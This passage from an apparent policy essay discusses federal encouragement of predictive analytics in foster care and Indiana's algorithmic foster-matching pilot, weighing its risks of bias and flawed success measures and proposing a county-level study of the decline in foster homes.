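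### Federal policy and Indiana's matching pilot

US policy is moving towards using predictive models in decisions about individual families. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on foster care that directs federal agencies to expand states' use of technology, including predictive analytics and AI, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). The grants that the Administration for Children and Families awarded in 2026 fit this aim.

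Indiana's Department of Child Services received one of these grants, worth $600,000. The department will build an algorithm to match children with foster families based on patterns in successful past placements. Foster parents and staff will see the results, and staff will be able to override a match. Harmony Gist, the department's chief of staff, expects the tool to use AI, which internal confidentiality rules currently limit. Gist described the current matching method as unstructured and based on intuition.

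Indiana needs a better way to find homes for foster children. Nearly 11,500 children in the state were living away from home in October 2026, and 228 children spent more than 23 hours in a department office during 2025 because staff had nowhere to place them. The head of The Villages, a nonprofit that places foster children, hopes the tool will save its staff from searching a large spreadsheet by hand, but others in the state worry about bias and privacy.

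Matching children with homes allocates something scarce, even if it seems gentler than deciding whom to investigate. If the algorithm learns that certain children do well in the most sought-after homes, it may keep matching similar children with those homes and leave others waiting. The records also don't show how each child would have fared in the homes that staff passed over. And the department will have to define success. A placement may have lasted because it suited the child or because the child had nowhere else to go.

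The department could use the same data for forensic social science, which would not require scoring individual children. Since January 2025, the number of foster homes in Indiana has fallen faster than the number of children living away from home, and a matching algorithm can only distribute the homes that remain. By comparing counties, the department could find out where foster parents are leaving and whether the losses follow changes in payments, caseworker turnover or the support that families receive. It would then need to test the likely causes, for example by raising support in some counties before others.
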